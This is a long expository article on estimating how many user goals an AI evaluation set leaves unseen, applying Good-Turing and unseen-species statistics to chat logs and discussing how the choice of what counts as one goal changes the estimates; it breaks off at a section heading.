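# Estimating how many user goals an AI evaluation set leaves unseen

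## Why an evaluation set leaves some user goals out

An evaluation set is a fixed collection of prompts that researchers use to test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They run the model on every prompt, grade each answer (with human raters, a checklist or a second model) and average the grades. People use the average to predict how well the model will handle requests outside the set.

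That prediction is harder for open-ended chat than for a subject like school arithmetic, because there is no syllabus of what people ask for. They want cover letters, bug fixes, bedtime stories and advice about landlords. A user goal here is what a person wants from a request, and two differently worded requests can share the same goal. Some tests check only whether a model follows the instruction it is given. Others aim to measure steerability, which in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) means how reliably a model satisfies a wide range of specific user goals. A test that includes only a narrow range of goals is a poor measure of steerability.

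### From chat logs to test prompts

Researchers wrote some of the early prompts by hand, and more recent ones often come from chat logs, which are records of real conversations between users and a model. Much of this work uses two public logs. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released one million conversations that visitors to their free website had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model at a time or compare two in a game-like format called Chatbot Arena. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses and were in more than 150 languages.

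The other log, WildChat, comes from offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts collected anonymously. *WildChat* (2024) reports one million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) dates their collection from April 2023 to May 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a later release, WildChat-4.8M, which includes conversations up to the end of July 2025.

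A million conversations is too many to grade for every new model, so benchmark builders cut them down. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, started from WildChat and ended with 1,024 tasks. They removed very short and very long queries, conversations of more than five turns, and anything non-English or toxic. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device. Three language models then rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks, and the team dropped those that all three rated easy. The team drew 1,500 of the rest at random, and human reviewers removed the nonsensical ones.

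Li, Chiang and colleagues built the benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations, then used software to group the rest into 4,000 topics. A language model scored each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the team dropped low-scoring prompts and topics, such as "Flirty Texting Strategies". This left just over 500 topics. The team picked 250 of these at random and took two prompts from each, so the 500-prompt benchmark covers about one in sixteen of the 4,000 topics.

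The practice has since spread from chat to agents, which are programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *K-Bench* (2026), a test made of real requests to scientific agents, describes a recent example called RealClawBench. RealClawBench has 281 tasks reconstructed from developers' sessions with agents, and it excludes any task for which no one could write an automatic check.

### What chance alone leaves out

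Some goals are missing from these sets because a filter removed them. WildBench, for example, excludes requests in Portuguese. But many goals would still be missing even if a builder used no filters and drew prompts at random from everything users ask.

Take a goal that accounts for a share p of all requests. The chance that one random request has some other goal is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent requests all have other goals is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. For an evaluation set of WildBench's size and a log of one million requests, that gives:

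| How common the goal is | Chance that 1,024 requests miss it | Chance that 1,000,000 requests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 request in 1,000 | 36% | practically zero |
| 1 request in 10,000 | 90% | practically zero |
| 1 request in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 37% |

User goals that are rare individually can together make up a large share of requests. For example, a thousand goals that each account for one request in 10,000 make up a tenth of all requests, and a random set of 1,024 prompts would miss about 900 of them.

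The right-hand column of the table shows that even a log of a million requests will lack some user goals. Anyone who holds the log can, with enough work, list the goals that are in it but not in the evaluation set. But they can't list the goals missing from the log itself, so they have to estimate how many there are.

Chang and colleagues point out that people often ask a model to make a text "more formal and longer" but rarely more formal and shorter, so a benchmark built from logs will contain many requests of the first kind and few of the second. Instead of sampling goals from logs, they chose four measurable properties of a text (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length), treated a goal as a target position on those scales, and sampled targets evenly, 32 for each of 64 source texts. This works well for rewriting, where a handful of scales can describe a goal. It's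 much less clear which scales could describe everything people type into a chatbot, and without them logs are the main evidence about which goals exist.

### The naturalist's question

Biologists faced the same difficulty much earlier. In the early 1940s the naturalist Steven Corbet returned to England after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 620 species, 118 of them only once, 74 twice and 44 three times. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) repeats Bradley Efron's story that Corbet then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years of trapping. The question seems impossible to answer, because Corbet had no data on the species he hadn't caught.

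Fisher responded by looking for a pattern in the data Corbet did have. In *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals* (Fisher, Corbet and Williams, 1943), Corbet describes the species collectors usually find, "a majority being comparatively rare while only a few are common", and Fisher supplies a formula for how many species should be caught once, twice, three times and so on. For the Malayan butterflies, it predicts 135 species caught once (Corbet had 118), 67 caught twice (he had 74) and 45 caught three times (he had 44). If the number of species follows a regular curve from three catches down to one, extending the curve to zero may help estimate how many species Corbet never caught.

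Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, removed the need for the curve by showing how to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species while assuming almost nothing about how common each species is. The key formula came from Alan Turing, and Good gives him "a very large part of the credit" for the paper. Good also notes that the method isn't specific to animals, and mentions literary vocabulary and chess openings as other uses. It also applies to chatbot requests, where each request corresponds to a captured animal, each user goal to a species, and the log to the whole catch. Statisticians call any such class a "species".

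### Counting what turned up once

These methods ignore most of what is in a sample. They don't use the names of the goals or the wording of the requests, only how many goals turned up how often. Suppose a log contains just ten requests, and someone has sorted them by goal:

| User goal | Requests in the sample | Times seen |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten a text | "Make this email shorter"; "Cut my cover letter to half a page"; "Trim this paragraph" | 3 |
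| Repair code | "Fix the bug in this loop"; "Why does my script crash?" | 2 |
| Translate a text | "Put this menu into Spanish" | 1 |
| Write a poem | "A birthday poem for my aunt" | 1 |
| Explain an idea simply | "Explain photosynthesis to a child" | 1 |
| Plan a trip | "Three days in Lisbon, please" | 1 |
| Make a text more formal but shorter | "Make this stiffer, and halve it" | 1 |

A goal that appears exactly once in the sample is a singleton, and one that appears exactly twice is a doubleton. The number of goals that appear exactly k times is written fk, so f1 is the number of singletons and f2 the number of doubletons. Here f1 = 5, f2 = 1 and f3 = 1. Adding these gives the number of distinct goals, 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Multiplying each by its k before adding gives the number of requests, 5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 10.

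The missing entry is f0, the number of goals that people have but that never appear in the sample. Everything that follows is an attempt to learn about f0, or about the requests that belong to those unseen goals, from f1, f2 and the other counts. The counts also depend on the sorting rule. If we treat the last row of the table as a kind of shortening and merge it into the top row, f1 falls from 5 to 4.

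### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How much does the evaluation set miss?" could mean at least three things, and the answers can be wildly different.

The number of unseen goals could mean the share of future requests that have an unseen goal. This unseen share is the probability that the next request has a goal absent from the sample. Statisticians call it the missing mass, and one minus the unseen share is the sample coverage. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Somebody draws balls one at a time, notes each one's colour and puts it back, then wants to know what proportion of the balls in the urn have a colour that has not been drawn.

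The question could also be how many goals are unseen, a number written f0. Adding f0 to the number of goals already seen gives the richness, the total number of distinct goals. In the urn, f0 is the number of colours not yet drawn, which can be large even when those colours make up a tiny proportion of the balls. If unseen goals account for 1% of requests, there could be ten of them, each making up one request in 1,000, or 10,000 of them, each making up one in a million. The difference matters little to a developer who wants to know how many users will be poorly served, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to write a test prompt for every goal.

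Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, separates these questions by asking how long the return expedition will be. If Corbet goes back to catch a single butterfly, the chance that it will be a new species is the unseen share. If he goes back forever, he will eventually find every species, and the question becomes one of richness. Corbet's own question, about two more years, lies between the two. Orlitsky and colleagues give an answer of 75 new species, from a later improvement on Fisher's method. That figure is a forecast of what one more trip of the same length would find, not an estimate of how many unseen species Malaya had left. Eriksson's other example is software, where the number of bugs in a program differs from the number that users will hit this year. Good also kept mostly to the unseen share, and said that for the most part his paper would not attempt to estimate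 the number of unseen species.

Finally, the question could be how well the model does on the unseen goals. The counts f1, f2 and f3 can't answer this, because they are the same for any two models tested on the same ten requests, even though one model might handle unfamiliar requests well and the other badly. To find out, someone has to give the models rare requests and grade the answers.

### From rare goals to misleading scores

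There is a tempting argument that runs from the counts to a verdict on a model's score. Laid out step by step, it goes like this:

1. People can sort requests into distinct goals.
2. The log is a random sample of the requests that matter.
3. The rare goals in the log carry information about the goals absent from it.
4. Models do worse on rare goals than on common ones.
5. So an estimate of what is unseen shows how far a model's score can mislead.

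We need Premise 1 because we can't count singletons and doubletons until someone has decided which requests go together. Corbet could rely on taxonomists for that. For chat, Zhu and colleagues use a version of WildChat that separates what a user asks for from the surrounding phrases, and Li and colleagues group requests with clustering software. Either way, someone has to choose a rule for when two requests express the same goal.

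Premise 2 contains two claims. "Random" means that every request in the log is an independent draw from the same mix of goals, like the balls drawn from the urn. "That matter" means that this mix is the one the score is supposed to be about, such as the requests a company's own customers will make next year. Researchers assume something similar whenever they use a benchmark to represent real use. For instance, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) measures performance on "real-world" tasks using WildBench's 1,024 conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson, however, warn that heavy, skilled users are over-represented in WildChat.

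Premise 3 relies on the statistical idea from Turing and Good. If half of the goals in a log appeared only once, those goals were included largely by luck, and others like them were presumably left out. There is little reason to think that many are missing if every goal in the log appeared fifty times. Lee and Böhme make this precise by showing that the expected value of the unseen share depends almost entirely on the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, with a remainder that shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. This holds even when the total number of goals is unknown.

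Premise 4 is about models, whereas the earlier premises are about requests. One reason to expect it to hold is that a model has probably had less training on requests that few people make. Chang and colleagues raise a related concern that benchmarks full of common requests are a poor guide to how well a model can be steered towards uncommon ones.

The conclusion depends on premise 4 as well as premises 1 to 3. Premises 1 to 3 give the share of future traffic for which the evaluation set contains no direct evidence. Premise 4 gives the direction of the error, since a model that does worse on rare goals will have a score that is too high. If the model did equally well on seen and unseen goals, the average would still be right even if the set lacked a third of all traffic.

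## What counts as one goal

People can sort requests into distinct goals in many different ways, and the counts can change a great deal. Here are the ten sample requests from earlier under the original rule, a stricter one and a looser one:

| Two requests share a goal if... | Distinct goals | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one answer would serve both | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| they ask for the same operation (the earlier rule) | 7 | 5 | 1 |
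| they have the same broad heading: edit a text, repair code, or write something new | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Under the strict rule, even "Make this email shorter" and "Trim this paragraph" have different goals, because the texts differ. Every request is then a singleton, which suggests that nearly everything people want is still unseen. Under the loose rule, there are no singletons and the sample looks complete. All of these rules are defensible, and we can't determine from the ten requests which to use.

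Researchers usually sort real requests in one of three ways. They assign each request to a category from a fixed list, use software to group requests that are similar enough, or describe each goal by its position on a few measured scales. Chang and colleagues' example of "make this more formal and longer" and "make this more formal but shorter" is a good test of all three methods, because the requests share most of their words but a user who wanted one result would be annoyed to get the other.

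### A fixed list of categories

The simplest rule is to count each task on a pre-written list as one goal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts conversations using O*NET, a database that Anthropic says lists the tasks of around 800 US occupations. In the January edition of its *Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) found over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai. The most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of usage, and the top ten made up 24%.

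With a fixed list of tasks, no estimate is needed, because subtracting the tasks that appeared from the total gives the number unseen. But this number leaves out any goal that isn't on the list. A request that fits none of the tasks is put under the nearest one or in a leftover category, and neither adds a new goal to the count. An occupational list is also unlikely to separate the test pair, since both requests are editing work and job descriptions don't usually say whether the editor makes texts longer or shorter.

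How finely a list divides requests depends on what its writers wanted to know. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what Claude produced, using just over 30 types of output, such as explanations (17% of conversations) and documents and reports (15%). A log of a million conversations would almost certainly contain every common type on that list, so someone who defined goals by output type could report near-perfect coverage. Defining goals by O*NET task would give a lower figure for the same log.

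Some lists have more than one level. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot, uses broad intents such as content generation and programming assistance, with narrower intents inside each. The researchers built the list partly by running software on WildChat and partly from categories chosen by product managers. They then classified one random user message per conversation, giving the classifier three other messages as context because a message like "give me 10 more" is ambiguous by itself. Before sorting starts, then, someone has to choose whether to sort messages or whole conversations.

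People can disagree about how to label a prompt even when the list of goals is short. For *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of prompts to models that can search the web, three researchers wrote a list of nine intents and labelled 100 prompts with it. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 for the main intent and 0.79 when they also accepted a match with the second choice. Kappa is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. A useful list can't be much coarser than nine categories, and a list of thousands gives people many more ways to disagree.

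Many teams now have a language model sort the requests, which lets the list of goals grow as new requests arrive. The granularity then depends on the wording of the model's instructions. *RAILS* (2026), a method for sorting large numbers of texts, instructs the model to keep requests together if the specific actions differ slightly. It also includes the instruction "When in doubt between similar intents, use the broader/more established category." These instructions are sensible for making tidy categories, but they make rare goals harder to count. The doubtful cases are often the rare ones, and each time the model moves one into an established category, a singleton disappears. For example, "Make this more formal but shorter" would probably end up in a big category for editing.

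### Similarity with a cut-off

Clustering software can compare requests without a list, using an embedding model that converts each request into a long row of numbers. We can picture each row as an arrow, with requests about similar things pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher picks a cut-off, such as 0.9, and two requests match if their similarity reaches it.

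The number of goals depends on the clustering method as well as the cut-off. "Make this more formal" might match both requests in the test pair, even if they don't match each other. Some methods would then join all three into one goal, and others would split them up.

The test pair is difficult for embeddings because the two requests have the same topic and differ only in direction. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity mainly reflects topic and leaves out things like negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that two long, nearly identical sentences about grants for Fulbright scholars had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when the researchers negated one of them.

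Opposites can also be wrongly grouped together. Tosun and Ezerceli (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, grouped 15 million Turkish words and phrases by meaning. They report that raising the similarity cut-off often still leaves opposites in the same group, so they trained a separate model to tell synonyms from antonyms.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains that a better cut-off may not help, because a cut-off works only if every true match has a higher similarity than every false one. Suppose "make this more formal and longer" has a similarity of 0.88 to its paraphrase, "expand this in a more businesslike tone", but 0.93 to "make this more formal but shorter". Any cut-off that accepts the paraphrase then also accepts the request for shorter text, and raising the cut-off enough to reject that request also rejects the paraphrase, which splits one goal into two.

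### How often similar requests are false matches

Some of the best evidence on false matches comes from semantic caches, which save money by storing a chatbot's past answers and reusing one when a new request is similar enough to an old one. A wrong match gives a user the answer to somebody else's question, so developers have a good reason to check the matches.

In an early test on real chat requests, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *InstCache*, ran a cache called GPTCache on English requests from WildChat. It claimed a match for 22.00% of requests at a cut-off of 0.9, and for 17.68% at a cut-off of 0.95. The team then asked a language model, DeepSeek V3, whether the two requests in each match would have similar answers. The model rejected 29.86% of the matches at 0.9 and 33.55% at 0.95. Multiplying these out gives the following shares of all requests:

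| Cut-off | Claimed matches | Good matches | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22.00% | 15.43% | 6.57% |
| 0.95 | 17.68% | 11.75% | 5.93% |

The stricter cut-off lost 3.7 percentage points of good matches and removed only 0.6 points of false ones.

The test used a small embedding model, so its exact rates are now mostly of historical interest, but false matches are still a problem. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) tested caches on about 210,000 requests from two public benchmarks. With a loose cut-off, the cache gave wrong answers to 11% to 34% of all requests. One of the paper's examples is the pair "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which are very similar but need different answers.

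They also tried having a second model check the doubtful matches. An off-the-shelf checker helped slightly on the chat-style benchmark but made results worse on the one made of search queries. Training the checker on labelled pairs from the same data helped much more. Given one good match and one false match, the trained checker scored the good one higher 88% of the time on one benchmark (up from 72%) and 71% on the other (up from 60%). Xin and Abouelseoud add that the benchmarks' own labels are unreliable for very similar pairs, which makes the error rates look worse than they are.

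A false match for a cache isn't always a false match for someone counting goals. A cache should match two requests only if they have the same answer, which is the strictest of the three rules applied to the ten sample requests. One false match that Zou and colleagues list pairs a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness with one about Hugh Everett's. A cache would return the wrong answer, but both questions could reasonably count as "explain a thinker's views". The 30% figure therefore probably overstates how often a cut-off would merge separate goals. Merging the test pair would be a mistake for both purposes, since the user wants a different kind of change in each, as well as a different answer.

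### Rules that create or remove singletons

The strictest rule counts two messages as the same goal only if their wording is identical. Zou and colleagues removed trivial messages from WildChat, along with identical messages from the same IP address, and found that only 3.7% of the remaining instructions were repeats. Under this rule, nearly every goal would appear only once.

A logical test can avoid merging opposites, but it also splits goals very finely. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) put two of a model's answers to a question in the same class only if each implies the other, and then apply Good and Turing's method to the classes. Applied to requests, this rule would separate the test pair, because nobody can make a text both longer and shorter. It would also separate "make this more formal" from "make this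 more formal and longer", since a request for formality doesn't imply one for length. Every added detail would create a new goal, and people add plenty of details to their requests.

Other settings remove singletons altogether. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) sorted 103,248 rounds of chat, labelling some from system logs and clustering the rest, with a minimum of 25 rounds per cluster. That minimum is reasonable for finding common topics, but it makes f1 through f24 zero among the clusters, whatever people asked for. Anthropic's January report similarly restricts one of its comparisons to O*NET tasks with at least 100 observations. Applying a formula based on singletons to groups like these would give an estimate of zero missing goals.

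### A goal as a point in a space

The four text attributes that Chang and colleagues use to define goals each have a formula:

- **Reading difficulty** is a school grade level, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word.
- **Formality** depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.
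- **Variety of vocabulary** depends on how long a stretch of text can run before its words become too repetitive.
- **Length** is based on the number of words.

These formulas give numbers of very different sizes, so the team put them on a common scale. They measured 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television synopses. For each attribute, they rescaled the range covering the middle 95% of the texts to run from 0 to 1, and set values below it to 0 and values above it to 1. For length, 0 corresponds to 78 words and 1 to 1,509, so a step of 0.1 is about 143 words.

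Every text and every goal is now a point with four coordinates. Suppose a text has a formality of 0.5 and a length of 0.5. "Make this more formal and longer" could mean a target of 0.8 on both, and "make this more formal but shorter" could mean 0.8 for formality and 0.2 for length. The targets are the same on formality but 0.6 apart on length, so they are clearly different goals under Chang and colleagues' definition.

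This space contains infinitely many points, but we can count goals if we group the changes by how people would word them. In the team's prompts, a change of less than 0.2 is "slightly" more or less, a change of more than 0.5 is "much" more or less, and anything in between has no modifier. That makes three sizes in two directions, or six levels per attribute. Each goal in their main test changes three of the four attributes. There are 4 ways to choose the attribute that stays the same and 6 × 6 × 6 ways to change the others, which gives

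4 × 6³ = 864 combinations.

Not all 864 combinations are possible for every text, since a text already near the top of the formality scale can't become much more formal. But the list is complete, so a test builder can count coverage instead of estimating it. If 2,048 prompts, the number in the team's main test, fell at random on 864 equally likely combinations, about 80 combinations would get no prompt, and anyone could identify them and write the missing prompts.

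The number 864 still depends on how finely we distinguish goals. If "slightly longer" and "much longer" count as the same goal, so that only direction matters, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 combinations. If users may change any number of attributes, each attribute has seven options (the six levels plus no change), which gives 7⁴ − 1 = 2,400 combinations, excluding the one in which nothing changes. The test pair changes only two attributes, so it is among the 2,400 combinations but not the 864.

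The goals in this space can be counted because it contains only those its designers thought of. Chang and colleagues looked through public chat logs for requests to rewrite a text. Some were about length and formality, but others were for text that was more polite, clearer, allegorical, "more human" or "more awesome". The space has no coordinates for these other requests. A test with all 864 combinations would cover the whole space but could still miss all of them, as well as requests about birthday poems and trips to Lisbon.

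Designers can add more attributes, but the list grows quickly. Ten attributes with seven options each would give over 280 million combinations.

The formulas also don't always capture what people mean by the words. The team had a small language model pick which was longer, more formal and so on, the original text or the rewritten one. Its answers matched the formula 84% of the time on length, 73% on formality and reading difficulty, and 67% on vocabulary variety. Some of the mismatch may come from the small model's errors, but a prompt labelled "more formal" in the space may not be what a user would call more formal.

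### How far granularity can move the answer

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, show with real data how much the choice of granularity can matter. To look for the best possible prompt for a task, they collected short pieces of instruction, such as "no filler words", treated each distinct piece as a species, and estimated how many useful pieces they had yet to find. They did three separate runs for each of five benchmarks and collected 60 pieces per run.

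The team used word overlap to decide which pieces were the same, dividing the number of words that two pieces share by the number of different words in the two together. With a cut-off of 0.5, nearly every piece was its own species. Novelty, the number of singletons divided by the number of pieces collected so far, stayed near 1 throughout, which suggested that the team could keep finding new instructions indefinitely.

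With a cut-off of 0.25, many of the same pieces merged and the estimated totals became finite, at about 191 for HoVer, a fact-checking benchmark, and about 550 for IFBench, which tests instruction following. Spangher and colleagues conclude that granularity, not the task, determines whether the supply of new pieces runs out. The estimate also depended on the source of the pieces. For one benchmark, it was 337 with pieces from a small model and 1,061 with pieces from a frontier model.

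These are pieces of prompts written to improve a model's performance, so the totals don't directly measure user goals. Word overlap would also be a poor way to sort user requests. The test pair shares four words ("make", "this", "more" and "formal") out of eight different words, an overlap of 0.5, so the two requests would match even at the stricter cut-off. "Expand this in a more businesslike tone" shares only two of eleven different words with "make this more formal and longer", an overlap of 0.18, so the paraphrase would not match at either cut-off. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge the problem with paraphrases and therefore treat their novelty figures as upper bounds.

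Better software would fix some of these mistakes, but it can't determine which granularity we want. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) compares methods on 2,974 short requests that can be correctly grouped in two ways, by intent or by subject area. Two of the older methods received identical instructions for both tasks, so their input didn't indicate which grouping the researchers wanted. One tends to produce many small groups and the other a few large ones.

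### What a coverage figure must state

A claim like "this evaluation set covers 90% of requests" means very little unless we know the rule for sorting requests into goals. Whoever publishes the figure should say which log they used, whether they sorted single messages or whole conversations, and what rule they followed, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the sorting. For a fixed list, that means the list and the labelling instructions. For clustering, it means the embedding model, the cut-off, the joining method and any minimum cluster size. For a goal-space, it means the attributes and levels, and some account of the requests that don't fit.

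It would also help to have people check a sample of the sorting and to report separately how often the rule wrongly joined requests and how often it wrongly split them. Wrong splits tend to add singletons and wrong joins tend to remove them, so a combined error rate doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low. Publishing f1, f2 and the other counts would let readers redo the estimate.

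If the choice of what counts as one goal is arbitrary, the estimate of unseen goals is arbitrary too, however carefully someone describes that choice. I think reporting the estimate at several levels of granularity partly addresses this problem.

Suppose each coarse goal is made up of several fine ones. If a request's coarse goal is absent from the sample, its fine goal must be absent too, so the unseen share can only stay the same or fall as the goals get coarser. Merging goals that are in the sample can't create a singleton (a goal with only one request), because the merged goal has at least two requests. If the unseen share is 5% under the coarse rule and 12% under the fine one, any rule in between will give a share from 5% to 12%. If one evaluation set covers more than another at every granularity, we can compare them without agreeing on what counts as one goal.

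Sometimes, though, the range is too wide to help a developer decide whether to write more prompts. For the ten sample requests, the proportion of singletons runs from 0 to 100%. Reporting both ends still prevents anyone from publishing only the most flattering figure.

The developer has to choose a unit that suits their purpose. If they want to know where a model's score is reliable, two requests should share a goal when success on one is good evidence of success on the other. By that standard, the questions about Turing and Everett can probably share a goal, but the test pair probably can't, because Chang and colleagues found that models did worse at some unusual combinations of changes. A developer can check a proposed unit by grading several requests for each goal. If a model's results within a goal differ by more than the ordinary noise in the grades, the goal is too broad.

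That makes the unit much less arbitrary but ties it to a particular model. For a model that handles every rewriting request equally well, a single goal called "rewrite a text" is enough, while a weaker model may need hundreds.

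## The share of requests with unseen goals

Once someone has sorted a log by goal, estimating the unseen share takes a single division. The Good-Turing estimate is f1/n, the number of singletons divided by the number of requests. For the ten sample requests, five of which had a goal of their own, it is 5/10 or 50%. Ten requests are too few for that figure to mean much, so the examples from here on use a larger, made-up log:

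| Times a goal appears | Goals | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 |
| 4 | 18 | 72 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 | 12 | 120 |
| 28 | 4 | 112 |
| 29 | 4 | 116 |
| **Total** | **400** | **1,000** |

The eight most common goals account for 228 of the 1,000 requests, and goals that appear only once account for 250. The estimated share of requests with unseen goals is 250/1,000, or 25%.

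### Leaving out one request at a time

It isn't obvious why we can use goals that appeared once to learn about goals that never appeared. Turing came up with the formula while working on the Enigma code. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, he gave Good a simple demonstration that Good later forgot. In a passage that Chiu and Chao (2016) quote in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Good remembered only that it "involved cards or urn models in some way".

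*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives a simple one-page argument, which may or may not have been Turing's, for estimating how often a new request has a goal that isn't in the log. We can't look at future requests, but we can pretend that a request already in the log is new. For example, we can remove "A birthday poem for my aunt" and check whether any of the other 999 requests has the same goal. If none does, the poem's goal would have looked new to someone who had only those 999 requests. A goal that appears twice or more in the full log wouldn't look new, because at least one other request with that goal remains.

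A held-out request looks new exactly when its goal is a singleton. If we hold out each of the 1,000 requests in turn, 250 look new, or 25%.

The algebra is short too. Suppose a goal has a share p of all requests. For it to appear exactly once among n requests, one request must have it, which has probability p, and the other n − 1 must not, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The one request can be in any of n positions, so the chance is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all goals gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

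E[f1/n] = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

where E means the average over many logs of the same size and Σ means the sum over all goals, seen and unseen.

The right-hand side is also the expected unseen share for a log of n − 1 requests. Each goal is absent from such a log with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and an absent goal adds p to the unseen share. The two sides are equal for any number of goals, however common each one is.

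The estimate is therefore exactly right on average for a log of 999 requests. A log of 1,000 has a slightly smaller unseen share, so 25% is slightly too high. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that this bias is at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points here. We can estimate the actual bias from the doubletons as 2f2/n², which is about 0.01 points.

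Holding out requests also works with a similarity cut-off, which doesn't always sort requests into distinct groups. We hold out each request in turn and check whether any other request in the log is similar enough to match it. The proportion with no match estimates the chance that the next request will have none, provided that nobody adjusts the cut-off after seeing the result.

In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) proves that overlapping groups increase the worst-case squared error of this kind of estimate by at most a constant factor. The proof covers requests similar to something that appeared exactly once, exactly twice and so on, but doesn't extend to requests similar to nothing in the log.

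### What the 25% means

If we draw another request from the same mix, there is about a one in four chance that its goal isn't among the 400 in the log. An evaluation set with a prompt for each of those 400 goals would still not cover the goals behind about a quarter of requests.

The 25% is a share of requests, not of goals, so it doesn't imply that the 400 goals seen so far are 75% of the total, with about 133 left to find. About 250 of the next 1,000 requests should have goals that are absent from the present log, but some of those requests will share a goal, so they should add fewer than 250 goals to the list.

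The goals in the log account for every request in the log but only 75% of future requests, because many of the rare goals got into the log by chance. As Lee and Böhme point out, the goals that appear in a sample look more common than they really are, and the effect is largest for the rarest goals.

Holding out requests corrects for this as well. If we hold out a request whose goal appeared twice in the log, that goal appears exactly once among the remaining requests. There are 120 such requests, so about 12% of future requests should have one of the goals that appeared once in the log, even though those goals make up 25% of the log. In general, the estimated share of future requests with goals that appeared k times is (k + 1) times the number of goals that appeared k + 1 times, divided by n.

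This is useful when an evaluation set leaves out some of the goals in its log. Suppose a builder drops every goal that appeared only once, assuming it is probably noise. Then about 25% + 12% = 37% of requests have goals that are missing from the set. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate in a similar way for machine-learning systems in use, by counting situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

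### How far chance could move the estimate

Another 1,000 requests from the same users would contain a different number of singletons. In 1983 Esty published a formula for the resulting error, which Zhang and Zhang (2009), in *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage*, restate. The standard error is

√(f1(1 − f1/n) + 2f2) / n

For the log, the standard error is √(250 × 0.75 + 120) / 1,000 = √307.5 / 1,000, or about 1.75 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 21.6% to 28.4%. Rajaraman and colleagues derive the same expression by calculating the average squared error directly.

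This formula is easy to misapply. Zhang and Zhang use it on 2,568 gene fragments from tomato flowers, with 1,434 singletons and 253 doubletons. They estimate an unseen share of 55.8% and print an interval of 53.9% to 57.8%, but their counts give 53.3% to 58.4%. The printed interval is close to what we get if we leave out the 2f2 term.

The interval is also slightly unusual because the unseen share it estimates depends on which goals happened to get into the log, rather than being a fixed fact about users. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang explain that if we collected many logs and computed an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the unseen share of their own log.

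They checked this by drawing samples from artificial populations in which the true share was known. Esty's interval contained the true share less often than a slightly wider one, which uses √(f1 + 2f2) / n as the standard error. For the log, this standard error is 1.92 percentage points, which gives an interval of 21.2% to 28.8%. The difference is small here, but it was considerable in some of their simulations, so the wider interval is the safer choice.

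Both intervals fail when there are no singletons or doubletons, because they shrink to exactly zero. For samples with very few of either, Chang, Grabchak and Zhang recommend an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If a log of 1,000 requests had no singletons, that interval would run from zero to about 0.37%.

Rajaraman and colleagues show that for large samples the average squared error of f1/n is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the mix of goals. At 1,000 requests, that means a typical error of at most about 2.5 percentage points. They also show that no estimator can guarantee an average squared error below about 0.25/n, or a typical error of 1.6 points at 1,000 requests, so a better method could not reduce the worst-case error by much.

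### Small errors that are large in proportion

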